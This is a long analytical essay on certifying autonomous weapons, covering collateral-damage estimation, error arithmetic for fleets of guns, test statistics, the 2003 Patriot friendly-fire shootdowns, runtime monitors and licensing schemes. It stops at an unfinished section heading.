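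People can still get hurt when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders not to treat the results as an exact science. The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off the enemy's ammunition, and people whose presence nobody could predict, such as passing pedestrians and drivers. It is not required for heavy machine guns and similar weapons firing at targets on the ground, because the danger comes from where the bullets land rather than from an explosion.

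The calculation's most serious omission is that the target may be the wrong one. It assumes that the identification is correct, although according to a footnote, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. Even a perfect estimate for the Belgrade strike would have assumed that the building was a supply agency, which was actually elsewhere. This matters more for autonomous weapons, because identification is one of the tasks that people want to hand over to them.

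An analyst also needs a target to draw a hazard area around, and somebody about to activate an autonomous weapon doesn't have one. Under the American method for moving targets, analysts may instead draw the areas around civilian objects along a vehicle's likely route, and rate any strike inside one as high. An army could program the same areas into an autonomous weapon as places it must not attack, which would protect the houses on the map but not the people walking between them.

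However, these estimates do not set limits. The French forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as a way to support decisions rather than restrict them, and the American method also leaves the decision to the commander. The casualty cut-off came closer to being a limit, but Defense Daily reports that it disappeared from American doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Department of Defense maintains that its estimates are rigorous and its method is regularly updated. In either case, a certificate would need fixed numbers, because the gun can only apply the limits people have given it and cannot reconsider a decision in light of an estimate, as a commander can.

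Even when the risk of each strike is carefully estimated, the strikes together can do enormous damage. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied the battle in which American and Kurdish forces took the Syrian city of Raqqa from Islamic State. It found that the main causes of civilian casualties were conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). RAND did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law. But *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) reports that the coalition had concentrated on the risk of each strike and largely ignored the long-term effects on people's livelihoods, and the destruction left the city with little future.

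### Four hundred guns

The same thing could happen with autonomous weapons, because a decision that seems harmless at one depot may be repeated at hundreds. Suppose a defensive gun has a 0.001 chance of wrongly attacking each harmless object it meets, and meets 50 of them per activation. On average, it makes one wrongful engagement every 20 activations. If the army activates 400 of these guns once a day for 100 days, it should expect 2,000 wrongful engagements in 40,000 activations.

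This calculation assumes that the error rate is correct and stays the same everywhere, that a gun attacks each object at most once, and that nobody repairs or withdraws a gun after a mistake. Whether the errors are independent affects the spread of the total but not its average. If they are independent, the total will almost certainly be between 1,850 and 2,150, with about 20 errors on a typical day.

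Suppose each gun can make at most 20 attacks per activation. On a typical day this cap prevents almost no wrongful engagements, because a gun that makes one mistake in 20 days will hardly ever make 20 in one day. The cap helps when something goes badly wrong, such as a faulty software update that makes every gun treat harmless objects as hostile. Each gun could then attack only 20 of the 50 objects it meets, so the fleet could make 8,000 wrongful engagements in a day instead of 20,000. These figures assume that the fault affects all 400 guns, that no gun uses any of its 20 attacks on a real enemy, and that nobody intervenes until the next day.

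Even if such a day is unlikely, it can greatly increase the expected total. A one-in-four chance of one such day during the 100 days adds about 2,000, as much as all the ordinary errors together.

The army therefore needs to limit the damage that the whole fleet can do, as well as the damage from each gun. If it installs each update on 40 guns and waits a day before continuing, the same fault can cause at most 800 wrongful engagements on the first day. It could also give one officer a switch that turns off every gun, but hackers could attack the radio link that the switch uses.

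The arithmetic also gives every wrongful engagement the same weight. At the depot, most of them would destroy somebody's quadcopter. At a checkpoint, the 2,000 harmless objects could be cars carrying families, and no army could reasonably call wrongful engagements there limited damage, even though each gun would go 20 days between mistakes.

### Phalanx and Iron Dome

Some weapons already come close to meeting the Red Cross limits. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles at short range. Anti-ship missiles carry no people, and few harmless objects fly towards a warship as fast as a missile does. The damage is limited largely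 by the task, which does not require the software to make fine distinctions.

Mistakes can still happen. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died. The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the dangers of autonomous weapons in war, and testing the gun on its own might never have revealed this interaction.

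Israel's Iron Dome fires guided interceptors at rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, so the battery can save its interceptors for rockets that threaten people or important sites. A rocket in flight is military by nature, so Iron Dome meets the limit on targets. But it does not meet the limit on the presence of civilians, read literally, because Israel uses it to protect towns, and the wreckage can fall on them.

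The limit makes more sense if it applies to the danger a weapon adds to what civilians already face, because forbidding a defensive weapon wherever civilians are present would stop it from protecting them. Intercepting a rocket bound for a block of flats meets this version of the limit, since falling wreckage is usually less dangerous than a rocket that arrives with its warhead intact. So does firing the Kyiv turrets at a drone that is about to hit something, but a drone that would have crashed in a field may be safer left alone.

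Iron Dome can also do harm by not firing. If the computer wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in open country, the rocket may kill people whom an interceptor could have saved. None of the eight limits caps this kind of harm, and a stricter cap on the number of attacks could increase it.

### Crews, power stations, swarms and borders

A tank is military by nature, so the Red Cross limits might allow an autonomous weapon to attack one in an empty desert. But a tank usually has three or four people inside. Attacking it cannot count as limited damage if "limited" means harm to objects only, but it might if "limited" means a low worst case, because the crew is small and its size is known. Even then, soldiers can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and a weapon that recognises the shape of a tank may not detect that its crew is trying to surrender. Attacks on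 drones and missiles don't raise this problem because nobody is on board.

Suppose a power station supplies both an army base and a hospital. At night there might be only two engineers on site, so an estimate of casualties from the blast alone could be very low. But patients may die when the hospital's generator runs out of fuel. The ICRC holds that attackers must count all reasonably foreseeable harm, however distant or delayed. Repairing the station a month later would reverse the damage to the equipment but not the deaths. A smaller warhead would not help much, since a small explosion in the right place can cut the power. The limit on types of target works better, because the station is at most a military object by use and so would be off limits to an autonomous weapon. The American method also gives some protection, because it lists power lines that serve civilians as protected objects,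 whatever their size.

An army can cap the total damage from a swarm without being able to predict it. Fifty drones that carry one kilogram of explosive each cannot deliver more than 50 kilograms, but they may react to one another in ways that nobody planned. They might all attack the same lorry or each attack a different one. The ICRC says the commander of a complex swarm would have to rely on probabilities, and that swarms based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature, which would already make them illegal. Someone who cared only about the worst case might still certify the swarm for use against warships far out at sea. Near a village, the ICRC clearly has the better argument, because 50 small explosions in 50 houses could kill many more people than 50 on one tank.

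A very small strike can also start or widen a war. Suppose a country places the depot gun near its border at a time of tension, and the gun shoots down a neighbour's observation drone. The wreckage lands in a field and hurts nobody, but the neighbour can't tell whether a person ordered the shot, and retaliates. None of the eight limits caps the damage that follows, because that depends on what the two governments decide.

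The American method deals with political consequences separately from casualties. Commanders classify a target as sensitive if the likely political consequences exceed a set threshold, even when the damage estimate is low, or if they cannot keep a weapon's effects from crossing a border. Such targets need special approval, which there is no time to get once a drone is approaching, so somebody would have to make the political judgement when deciding where to put the gun and when to switch it on. The gun's damage could count as limited in a full-scale war, where one more destroyed drone is unlikely to change much, but not on a tense border in peacetime, even with the same settings.

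## What tests can prove about a weapon's decisions

An ammunition box that holds only 20 bursts limits the damage the depot gun can do, however badly its software performs. The army still needs to know how often the gun will attack the wrong thing before the box is empty, and testing is the main way to find out. Tests can reveal a good deal about common errors in familiar conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about rare errors and untested conditions.

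### From requirements to use

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams to combine several kinds of test because no single kind produces enough evidence.

Testing starts with requirements, which must be specific enough for a weapon to fail. "The gun must tell enemy drones from civilian aircraft" is too vague, because almost any gun will do that some of the time. Testers can check a requirement such as "In visibility of more than three kilometres, the gun must fire on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless aircraft of the listed types." The Department of Defense admits that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, and wants testers to help write them.

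An army might also fail to notice that a system needs special testing at all. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Pentagon's AI centre once asked acquisition programmes to identify themselves if they involved AI. None responded, although the centre itself had counted several hundred such programmes.

Engineers next test the recognition software on labelled recordings of drones, geese and helicopters that its developers did not use in training, and count its mistakes. They also run the complete software in a simulation, much faster than real time, where it can encounter far more situations than anyone could stage. They then run it on the gun's computer to check whether it decides quickly enough.

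On a closed range, testers try the real gun against real quadcopters, or a mixture of real and simulated ones. The soldiers who will use the gun then take it into an exercise, using their own routines and radios. After the army accepts the gun, testers keep collecting data from it, and a red team keeps trying to make it fail. According to the Department of Defense, testing continues after acceptance because complete testing beforehand is often impossible, and many of the failures with the worst consequences happen very rarely.

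Later stages are generally more realistic but cover fewer situations. A simulated goose flies the way a programmer thinks geese fly, while a range trial may include real geese, but only a dozen. The guidebook therefore recommends running many cheap simulations first to find the conditions in which the software starts to fail, then running fewer, more realistic trials in those conditions. If the range results contradict the simulation, engineers have to correct the simulation and run it again.

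This is a good way to find faults, but it does not measure how often the gun will make mistakes in use. Trials that concentrate on difficult cases will exaggerate the error rate. If engineers then fix each fault and repeat the same trials, the results will look too good, because the engineers will have tuned the software to those trials. So the army also needs a final set of trials that represent ordinary use. The software must stay the same throughout these trials, and any later change requires retesting.

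Somebody then has to judge whether this evidence is enough. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is dependable enough for a specific use. Tate writes that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". For example, a thousand hours of testing the depot gun in a desert would support a certificate for a depot in a forest only if there were some reason to think that trees make no difference.

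### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the gun has a fixed probability *p* of firing on each harmless aircraft it meets. It spares any one aircraft with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, it spares *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run would have been surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening, so they solve

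(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

To show that the gun fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless aircraft, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. For 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000. A gun with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would get through 3,000 trials without a mistake at most about one time in twenty. The error rate of a gun that passes may be much lower than 1 in 1,000.

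A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a gun that fires on one harmless aircraft in 3,000 trials has a limit of roughly 1.6 in 1,000. Testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 in 1,000. They also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because the calculation does not hold if they carry on until the figures look good.

A team that flies 100 harmless aircraft past the gun every day would finish 3,000 trials in a month, but 300,000 would take more than eight years. In the fleet of 400 guns from the previous section, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 led to 2,000 wrongful engagements in 100 days. A month of trials without an error could only barely rule out that rate. To be confident of no more than about 20 wrongful engagements in the same period, the army would need all 300,000 trials.

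Small trials are even less informative. In the earlier example, the gun alone fired on 3 of 100 harmless aircraft, and a soldier with a telephone line fired on 1. The upper limit on the gun's error rate is about 7.6 per cent. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be luck, so showing that either is better would require a much larger trial.

The Department of Defense suggests using Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier evidence with new results. If simulations already give good evidence that errors are rare, testers may need fewer range trials. But the conclusion then depends on how reliable the simulations are, which the range trials were supposed to establish.

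### Trials that resemble the war

The limit of 3/*n* applies only to the kind of situation the trials sampled. Suppose the gun fires on 1 in 10,000 harmless aircraft in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog, and testers run all 3,000 trials on clear days. The gun has about a 74 per cent chance of making no mistakes, in which case the testers would report an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If a tenth of the harmless aircraft at the depot arrive in fog, the true rate is about 1.1 in 1,000, and more than nine-tenths of the wrongful engagements will happen in fog. The army could exclude fog from the operating envelope, provided somebody or something reliably detects the fog and switches the gun off.

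Trials can also be unrealistic because of the equipment used or what the crew knows beforehand. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, like an attacking fighter. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software, describes what congressional auditors found when they reviewed earlier tests of Aegis. Some took place on land, without missiles, on a version that differed from the one in service. At sea, crews could work out roughly what the simulated threat would be and where it would come from. They could also tell roughly when it would come, because aircraft left the test area beforehand. The navy could learn little from those tests about how a crew would cope with an unexpected aircraft in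 the Persian Gulf.

Soldiers may also start using a weapon for a purpose its testers never considered. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which aircrews later learnt to drop on moving vehicles. The crews could adjust their technique as they went, but an autonomous weapon would have to adapt by itself.

No test programme can cover every situation. The guidebook lists weather, terrain, background clutter, friendly forces and enemy tactics, and estimates that these could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Testers must therefore use the situations they tested to predict what will happen in the ones they didn't. This works for a bridge, because one that carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also carry 15. Tate warns that testers can't assume this of autonomous systems, which may work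 at two test points and fail in between.

The problem is worst with machine learning, where the software's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its designers' intentions. Engineers call a component a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not the reasons for the outputs. In the Department of Defense's example, a vision component may have learnt to stop a vehicle whenever it detects a certain shade of red. It would stop at every stop sign in a test where nothing else was that colour. The guidebook accepts that testers may not know how such components will perform in scenarios they haven't tested, and that representative training data are hard to get, especially for combat against a foreign enemy.

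One response is to find out how the software reaches its decisions. Porter and colleagues want testers to have access to the decision-making software, which manufacturers sometimes keep secret, and to build a model of what causes its choices. Tate similarly says that testers should care about the reasons for good behaviour, because those reasons also apply in situations that nobody will test. He cites an analysis of a self-steering car whose software made little use of the road surface and relied on features that showed where the road was not. A tester who knew this would want to try the car on a road with no clear edges. Such analyses can suggest where to look for failures, but testers still need trials to estimate the failure rate.

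### Enemies and repeated mistakes

Even perfectly realistic trials would not show how well the gun performs against an enemy who studies it. The calculation treats each new aircraft as a random draw from the same population as the trials, but an enemy doesn't choose aircraft at random. If only one drone design in 100,000 gets past the gun, the gun might look almost perfect after hundreds of thousands of random trials. But an enemy who captured a gun could search for the design that works, build a thousand copies and get them all through.

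The enemy could cause wrongful engagements too. If the gun identifies drones partly by how they approach, the enemy could fly its own drones along the route that rescue teams use. The army would then have to loosen the gun's criteria for firing, which would make the gun more likely to fire on rescue drones.

Adversarial testing, in which a red team or another program searches for weaknesses, is better preparation for this than random trials. However, the Department of Defense concedes that such testing relies on assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong. Porter and colleagues also suggest measuring how long an enemy needs to find a new weakness, compared with how long the army needs to correct it. This seems the right measure for a long war, though a quick correction is itself an update that nobody has had much time to test.

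The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and in software they often aren't. Suppose testers fly 30 models of quadcopter past the gun 100 times each, and it never fires. If the gun reacts to a given model in the same way every time, those 3,000 flights count as only 30 trials. The upper limit is then about 1 in 10, so up to a tenth of all quadcopter models might trigger the gun, and any that did would trigger it at all 400 depots. Testers would learn more by flying 3,000 different aircraft once each, in different weather and from different directions, but finding that many aircraft is much harder than repeating a flight.

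### How common the targets are

A weapon can have low error rates even if most of the objects it identifies as targets are harmless. Suppose its recognition system detects 99 per cent of targets and mistakes 0.5 per cent of harmless objects for targets. The table shows its results for 100,000 objects, depending on how many are targets.

| Targets among the objects | Targets detected | Harmless objects taken for targets | Share of detections that are right |
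|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 450 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 495 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 500 | 17% |

The system is the same in every row. In the first row, it finds 9,900 of 10,000 targets and mistakes 450 of 90,000 harmless objects for targets. In the last row, there are only 100 targets, but the system still mistakes about 500 harmless objects for targets, so five out of six detections are wrong.

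The number of mistakes hardly changes between the rows, but the number of real targets detected, which might justify those mistakes, falls from 22 for every mistake in the first row to one for every five mistakes in the last. A gun that performed acceptably during a week of heavy attacks could therefore be unacceptable in a quiet month, even with the same software.

Limits on use can help more here than better recognition. Suppose that in the last row all the real targets are fast, jet-powered drones and 99 per cent of the harmless objects are slow. If the gun considers only fast objects, 999 harmless ones remain, and it misjudges about 5 of them. About 95 per cent of its detections are then right. This assumes that the gun is no worse at judging fast harmless objects than slow ones, which testers would have to check.

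A published accuracy figure for automatic target recognition is of little use without the proportion of test objects that were targets, the kinds of harmless object included, the distance, the weather and the software version. The Ukrainian air force has given some of this information about its turrets. But even an accurate count of drones shot down doesn't show how many got past or how often the guns fired at something harmless. A certifying authority would need all these numbers.

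### The Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system encountered far more friends than enemies. Patriot fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each attack, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. secretary of defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, only about 5 per cent of the detections made by the system in the table would be right.

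Patriot did much better than that. It fired at all nine missiles, certainly or probably destroying every one, and none caused damage or deaths. But it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, Patriot made one fatal mistake per million. Testers would have needed three million trials without a fatal mistake to demonstrate that rate. Even at that rate, 2 of the 11 objects Patriot fired at were friendly.

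The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The programmed description of such missiles was very broad because it covered the many types available around the world. The inquiry thought it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

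The battery then sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave the crew no warning. Ground staff had checked the equipment before take-off. A second, unencrypted query might have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

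The battery was operating "autonomously", which in the British report means it had no direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired in accordance with the rules, and the missile killed both airmen.

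Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, though nobody was hurt. Patriot didn't fire, but the incident still shows a danger of faulty identification. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and later led the army's study of the shootdowns, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this happened. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile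 on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the batteries prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and a case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. The pilot's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, also said he did not hold the operators responsible, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

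### What testing had already found

Some of these faults had already appeared in training and testing. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. *Machine Failing* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that operational testing had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The army did not correct the fault or tell operators about it in training.

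Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley's studies had indicated that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. Patriot's designers had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to confuse with the enemy. The army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but changed its mind after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley repeated his warnings in 1992, but they had no effect.

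The false missile tracks appeared when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. *Machine Failing* describes this fault as hard to discover during development. Tests of a single battery could not have revealed it. The depot gun could have the same problem if the army installed two within range of each other's radar.

Testing had found at least two of Patriot's main weaknesses, and the army used the system anyway. More trials would not have solved that problem. Somebody needed the authority to keep Patriot out of automatic mode until the army had fixed those weaknesses.

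### Whether more human control would have helped

The Defense Science Board recommended more involvement by operators, better identification equipment and better communications. The army admitted in a 2003 briefing that twelve years of training for ballistic missiles had let operators' awareness of other air traffic decline, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley recalls a general asking how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

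*Machine Failing* is more sceptical. It argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot's classification, and blames a development process in which developers consulted users only when it was too late to change the design. The Tornado case largely supports this view. The crew had an unanswered query, a symbol for an approaching missile and about a minute to think. More independence of mind would have helped only if it had led them to wait, whereas the missing codes and a working link to headquarters would have given them a reason to hold fire.

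The F/A-18 case suggests that adding a person can create new faults. The standby rule was a sensible attempt to give people a second look, but it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. Tate asserts that systems that share decisions with people in real time need more elaborate assurance than fully autonomous ones. He offers no proof in his briefing, but the claim is plausible because testers of shared systems have to cover what people will misunderstand as well as what the machine will do.

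### Proofs and independent limits

Testers can replace some trials with formal verification, in which engineers describe a program and a requirement mathematically and prove that the program always meets the requirement. For the depot gun, they might prove that the software never sends a firing command after the twentieth attack, or while the barrel points outside its sector. A successful proof covers every possible input, including those that no tester would think of.

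The proof is only as reliable as the description, though. If the sensor that measures the barrel's angle is loose, the software may follow its rule while the gun points at a house. And nobody has a mathematical definition of what an enemy drone looks like through a camera, so engineers can't prove that the gun will recognise one. The Department of Defense warns that formal verification becomes expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. The method is more useful for checking the simple limits around a weapon's decision than for checking the target recognition that the decision depends on.

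Another approach is runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the main software during operation and blocks unsafe actions. The monitor could be a simple circuit that cuts power to the trigger if the barrel leaves its sector or the radar measures a speed below 400 km/h. The Department of Defense says a certifying authority can accept weaker evidence about the main software if a validated monitor is on board. This is reasonable for dangers the monitor can detect, but a monitor that checks only direction and speed would not stop the weapon from firing on a fast friendly aircraft in its sector.

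A monitor might also seem to greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the recognition software wrongly selects 1 in 1,000 harmless aircraft, and the monitor fails to block 1 in 100 of those errors. Together they would wrongly select and fail to block 1 in 100,000 harmless aircraft. Testers might hope to show this with 3,000 error-free trials of the software and 300 of the monitor, instead of 300,000 of the whole gun.

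The 300 trials must use aircraft that the software has already misclassified, because whatever caused that error might also cause the monitor to fail. If both rely on the same camera, for example, fog could make both fail at once. If the software errs once in 1,000 flights, finding 300 such aircraft would take about 300,000 flights, so the testers would not save any flights.

Engineers can avoid this problem if the monitor works without identifying the object. To test a device that keeps the barrel within its sector, for example, they can command the gun to aim outside the sector thousands of times and see whether the device stops it. They don't have to wait for the software to make a mistake. This is a good reason to prefer limits on direction, speed and number of attacks to a check by a second recognition program.

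Monitors also have drawbacks. The Department of Defense says that defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Tate adds that monitors can interact with the main software in ways that also need testing. A monitor that stops the gun when the radar data look odd would protect the television crew, but an enemy who learnt to make the data look odd could switch off the depot's defences.

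### Letting the gun watch first

The army could also collect evidence before it lets guns fire by themselves. Porter and colleagues compare certifying difficult systems to training doctors, who begin with less risky tasks under supervision. An autonomous system would do the same, while recording what it would have done if the army had trusted it with riskier ones. At the depot, soldiers would approve every shot for the first few months, and the computer would record each time it would have fired by itself.

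Recording what the guns would have attacked, without letting them fire, could provide far more trials than any range. The fleet of 400 guns meets 20,000 harmless objects a day, so it would meet 300,000 in 15 days. To count the wrongful engagements, the army needs to investigate only the objects that the guns would have attacked. If the guns wrongly chose to attack 1 in 1,000 harmless objects, the army would investigate about 20 of these a day, plus the real drones. Finding the drones that the guns would have missed takes more work, because the record doesn't distinguish them from the harmless objects that the guns ignored.

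These trials take place in the conditions that matter, but they are not independent. The same flock of geese may pass the same gun every morning, and 15 days of trials in June would not test the gun in snow. The enemy would also be responding to a gun that a soldier controls, and might change its tactics once the gun began to fire by itself. The army would therefore have to keep investigating the gun's mistakes after it removed the soldier, and be ready to put the soldier back.

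## Who sets the conditions of a certificate, and when it lapses

Somebody has to decide when the soldier may leave the depot gun to fire by itself, and when the soldier must come back. In 2016, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does studies for the Pentagon, argued that traditional testing would generally not be enough for autonomous systems, especially those that keep learning in service. They proposed a licence that covers a narrow use at first and widens as evidence builds up. Under such a licence, an army would keep revisiting its decision after the gun passes its final trials.

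### A licence in place of a pass mark

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) compares its scheme to a driving licence, which allows a person to drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. Driving a bus requires a separate licence. The licensing office considers the applicant's age, training and record as well as the road test. It claims to have enough assurance for the purpose, but not proof that the driver is safe. An autonomous system's licence would specify its missions, its surroundings and how people will work with it.

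Developers would back the licence with "dependability cases", a broader form of assurance case. Each case supports one claim. At the depot, one claim might be that the gun never fires on an aircraft slower than 400 km/h without the guard's approval. The evidence could include a mathematical proof about the software, trials of the radar and the radar's record at another site.

Testers also need a way to score what the system does, and they can often do this in hindsight without knowing the best choice in advance. For example, choosing a path over rough ground may be hard, but anyone can easily see that a vehicle has got stuck. Similarly, investigators can usually tell from the wreckage whether what the gun shot down was an attack drone. If someone collects the wreckage, experience in the field can therefore count as evidence.

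The paper illustrates the widening with a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. High winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. Later ones would add either stronger winds or obstacles, and only the last would allow both. The depot gun could start with a soldier approving every shot, then fire by itself on clear days, and then at night or in rain. It could fire by itself on rainy nights only after trials in those conditions.

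A licence can be limited to the part of a system that works, so an army can start using that part as soon as it is useful, whereas a single pass-or-fail test gives one verdict on the whole system. The licence can also be narrowed later. If a system has learnt something in service that makes it less dependable, testers may be able to reset it to its original state. Tate and colleagues conclude that the test phase may never end for such systems.

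The comparison with drivers has weaknesses. Someone who learns to drive in one town can usually drive in another, but the gun's software cannot be relied on to work in conditions it wasn't tested in. An examiner who passes a bad driver puts only one on the road, whereas approving faulty software puts the same fault in every gun that runs it. Evidence also accumulates fastest in easy conditions, so an impatient army may widen a licence after a thousand calm days, even though they show very little about how the gun would perform in a storm.

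According to the 2016 paper, testing methods were not yet good enough to support fielding systems that learn. Engineers lacked good ways to turn requirements in ordinary language into tests, to judge how much confidence a mixture of proofs and trials justifies, and to combine licences for parts into a licence for the whole. They also needed an efficient way to choose which tests to repeat after a change. Some of these gaps remain, since the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook still calls many requirements untestable. The paper also doesn't specify who should grant the licence, referring only to "the controlling authority".

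### What each expert knows

It takes several kinds of expertise to set even a simple condition, such as the rule that the depot gun may fire by itself only at aircraft faster than 400 km/h.

The commander knows what the enemy is sending and how badly the army needs the ammunition in the depot. Many attack drones have propellers and fly slowly, so the commander may ask for a speed threshold for automatic fire as low as 150 km/h. A lawyer would ask what else flies over the depot at that speed, and would find that medical helicopters do. Test engineers would report how accurately the radar measures speed, and might add that they have run no trials of automatic fire at targets slower than 400 km/h.

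Human-factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, might raise a problem that the others had missed. An aircraft flying at 390 km/h covers the last kilometre in about nine seconds, so the guard who has to approve that shot may have no time to judge it. The threshold would then create a band of speeds at which the gun is not allowed to decide but the guard has too little time to do so. The army could close the gap by giving the guard earlier warning, or by running more trials and lowering the threshold slightly.

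Weapons-safety specialists would ask what the gun does if the radar stops reporting a speed, and would want the gun to treat the aircraft as slow. Security specialists would ask who can change the number 400, and whether an enemy could change it over the radio link. Each group should be able to block the certificate over a problem in its own field. Since a lawyer can't vouch for the radar and an engineer can't say whether a helicopter is a lawful target, no group should be able to approve the certificate for the others.

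The commander also has to understand what the specialists wrote. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that soldiers will decide when to deploy these systems, so they must know the systems' limits and recognise when they should not delegate a decision (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026).

### How many mistakes are acceptable

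Suppose the engineers offer two settings. With the cautious one, the gun fires on 1 in 10,000 harmless fast aircraft and misses 15 of every 100 attack drones. With the less cautious one, it fires on 1 in 1,000 harmless fast aircraft and misses 5 of every 100 attack drones. Specialists can check all four figures, but the choice depends on how much risk to other people's lives the army should accept to protect its own soldiers and ammunition.

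The number of guns matters as much as the error rate. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 trials without an error support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If each gun meets one harmless fast aircraft a week, ten guns will meet 260 in six months. At that upper limit, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 0.26, and the chance of at least one is about 23 per cent. With 400 guns, the expected number is about 10. Somebody could reasonably accept the first risk and reject the second, although the technical evidence is the same.

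The depot's commander is a poor choice to set the certificate's conditions, because drones the gun misses hit the commander's own soldiers, while many wrongful engagements hit other people. The manufacturer is also a poor choice because it wants to sell guns, and engineers have no mandate to decide how much risk to strangers' lives is acceptable. A minister who answers to a parliament has a better but imperfect claim, since the people at risk from the gun may be foreigners who can't vote. The minister should at least hear from someone who speaks for them, such as the civil aviation authority or the local mayor.

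The law also limits what the minister may accept. A tolerated error rate is an allowance for mistakes that nobody has foreseen. If the army discovers that the gun fires on a particular type of air ambulance, it can't keep using the gun near air ambulances, even if the gun's overall error rate is still within the allowance.

Officials do make such value judgements, but often in very general terms. In a speech in January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. His office entitles him to weigh those risks. However, his statement covers all military AI and contains no numerical limit, so nobody could later show that a particular weapon had exceeded one. A certificate would require the official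 to sign a numerical limit for one weapon.

### A model certificate

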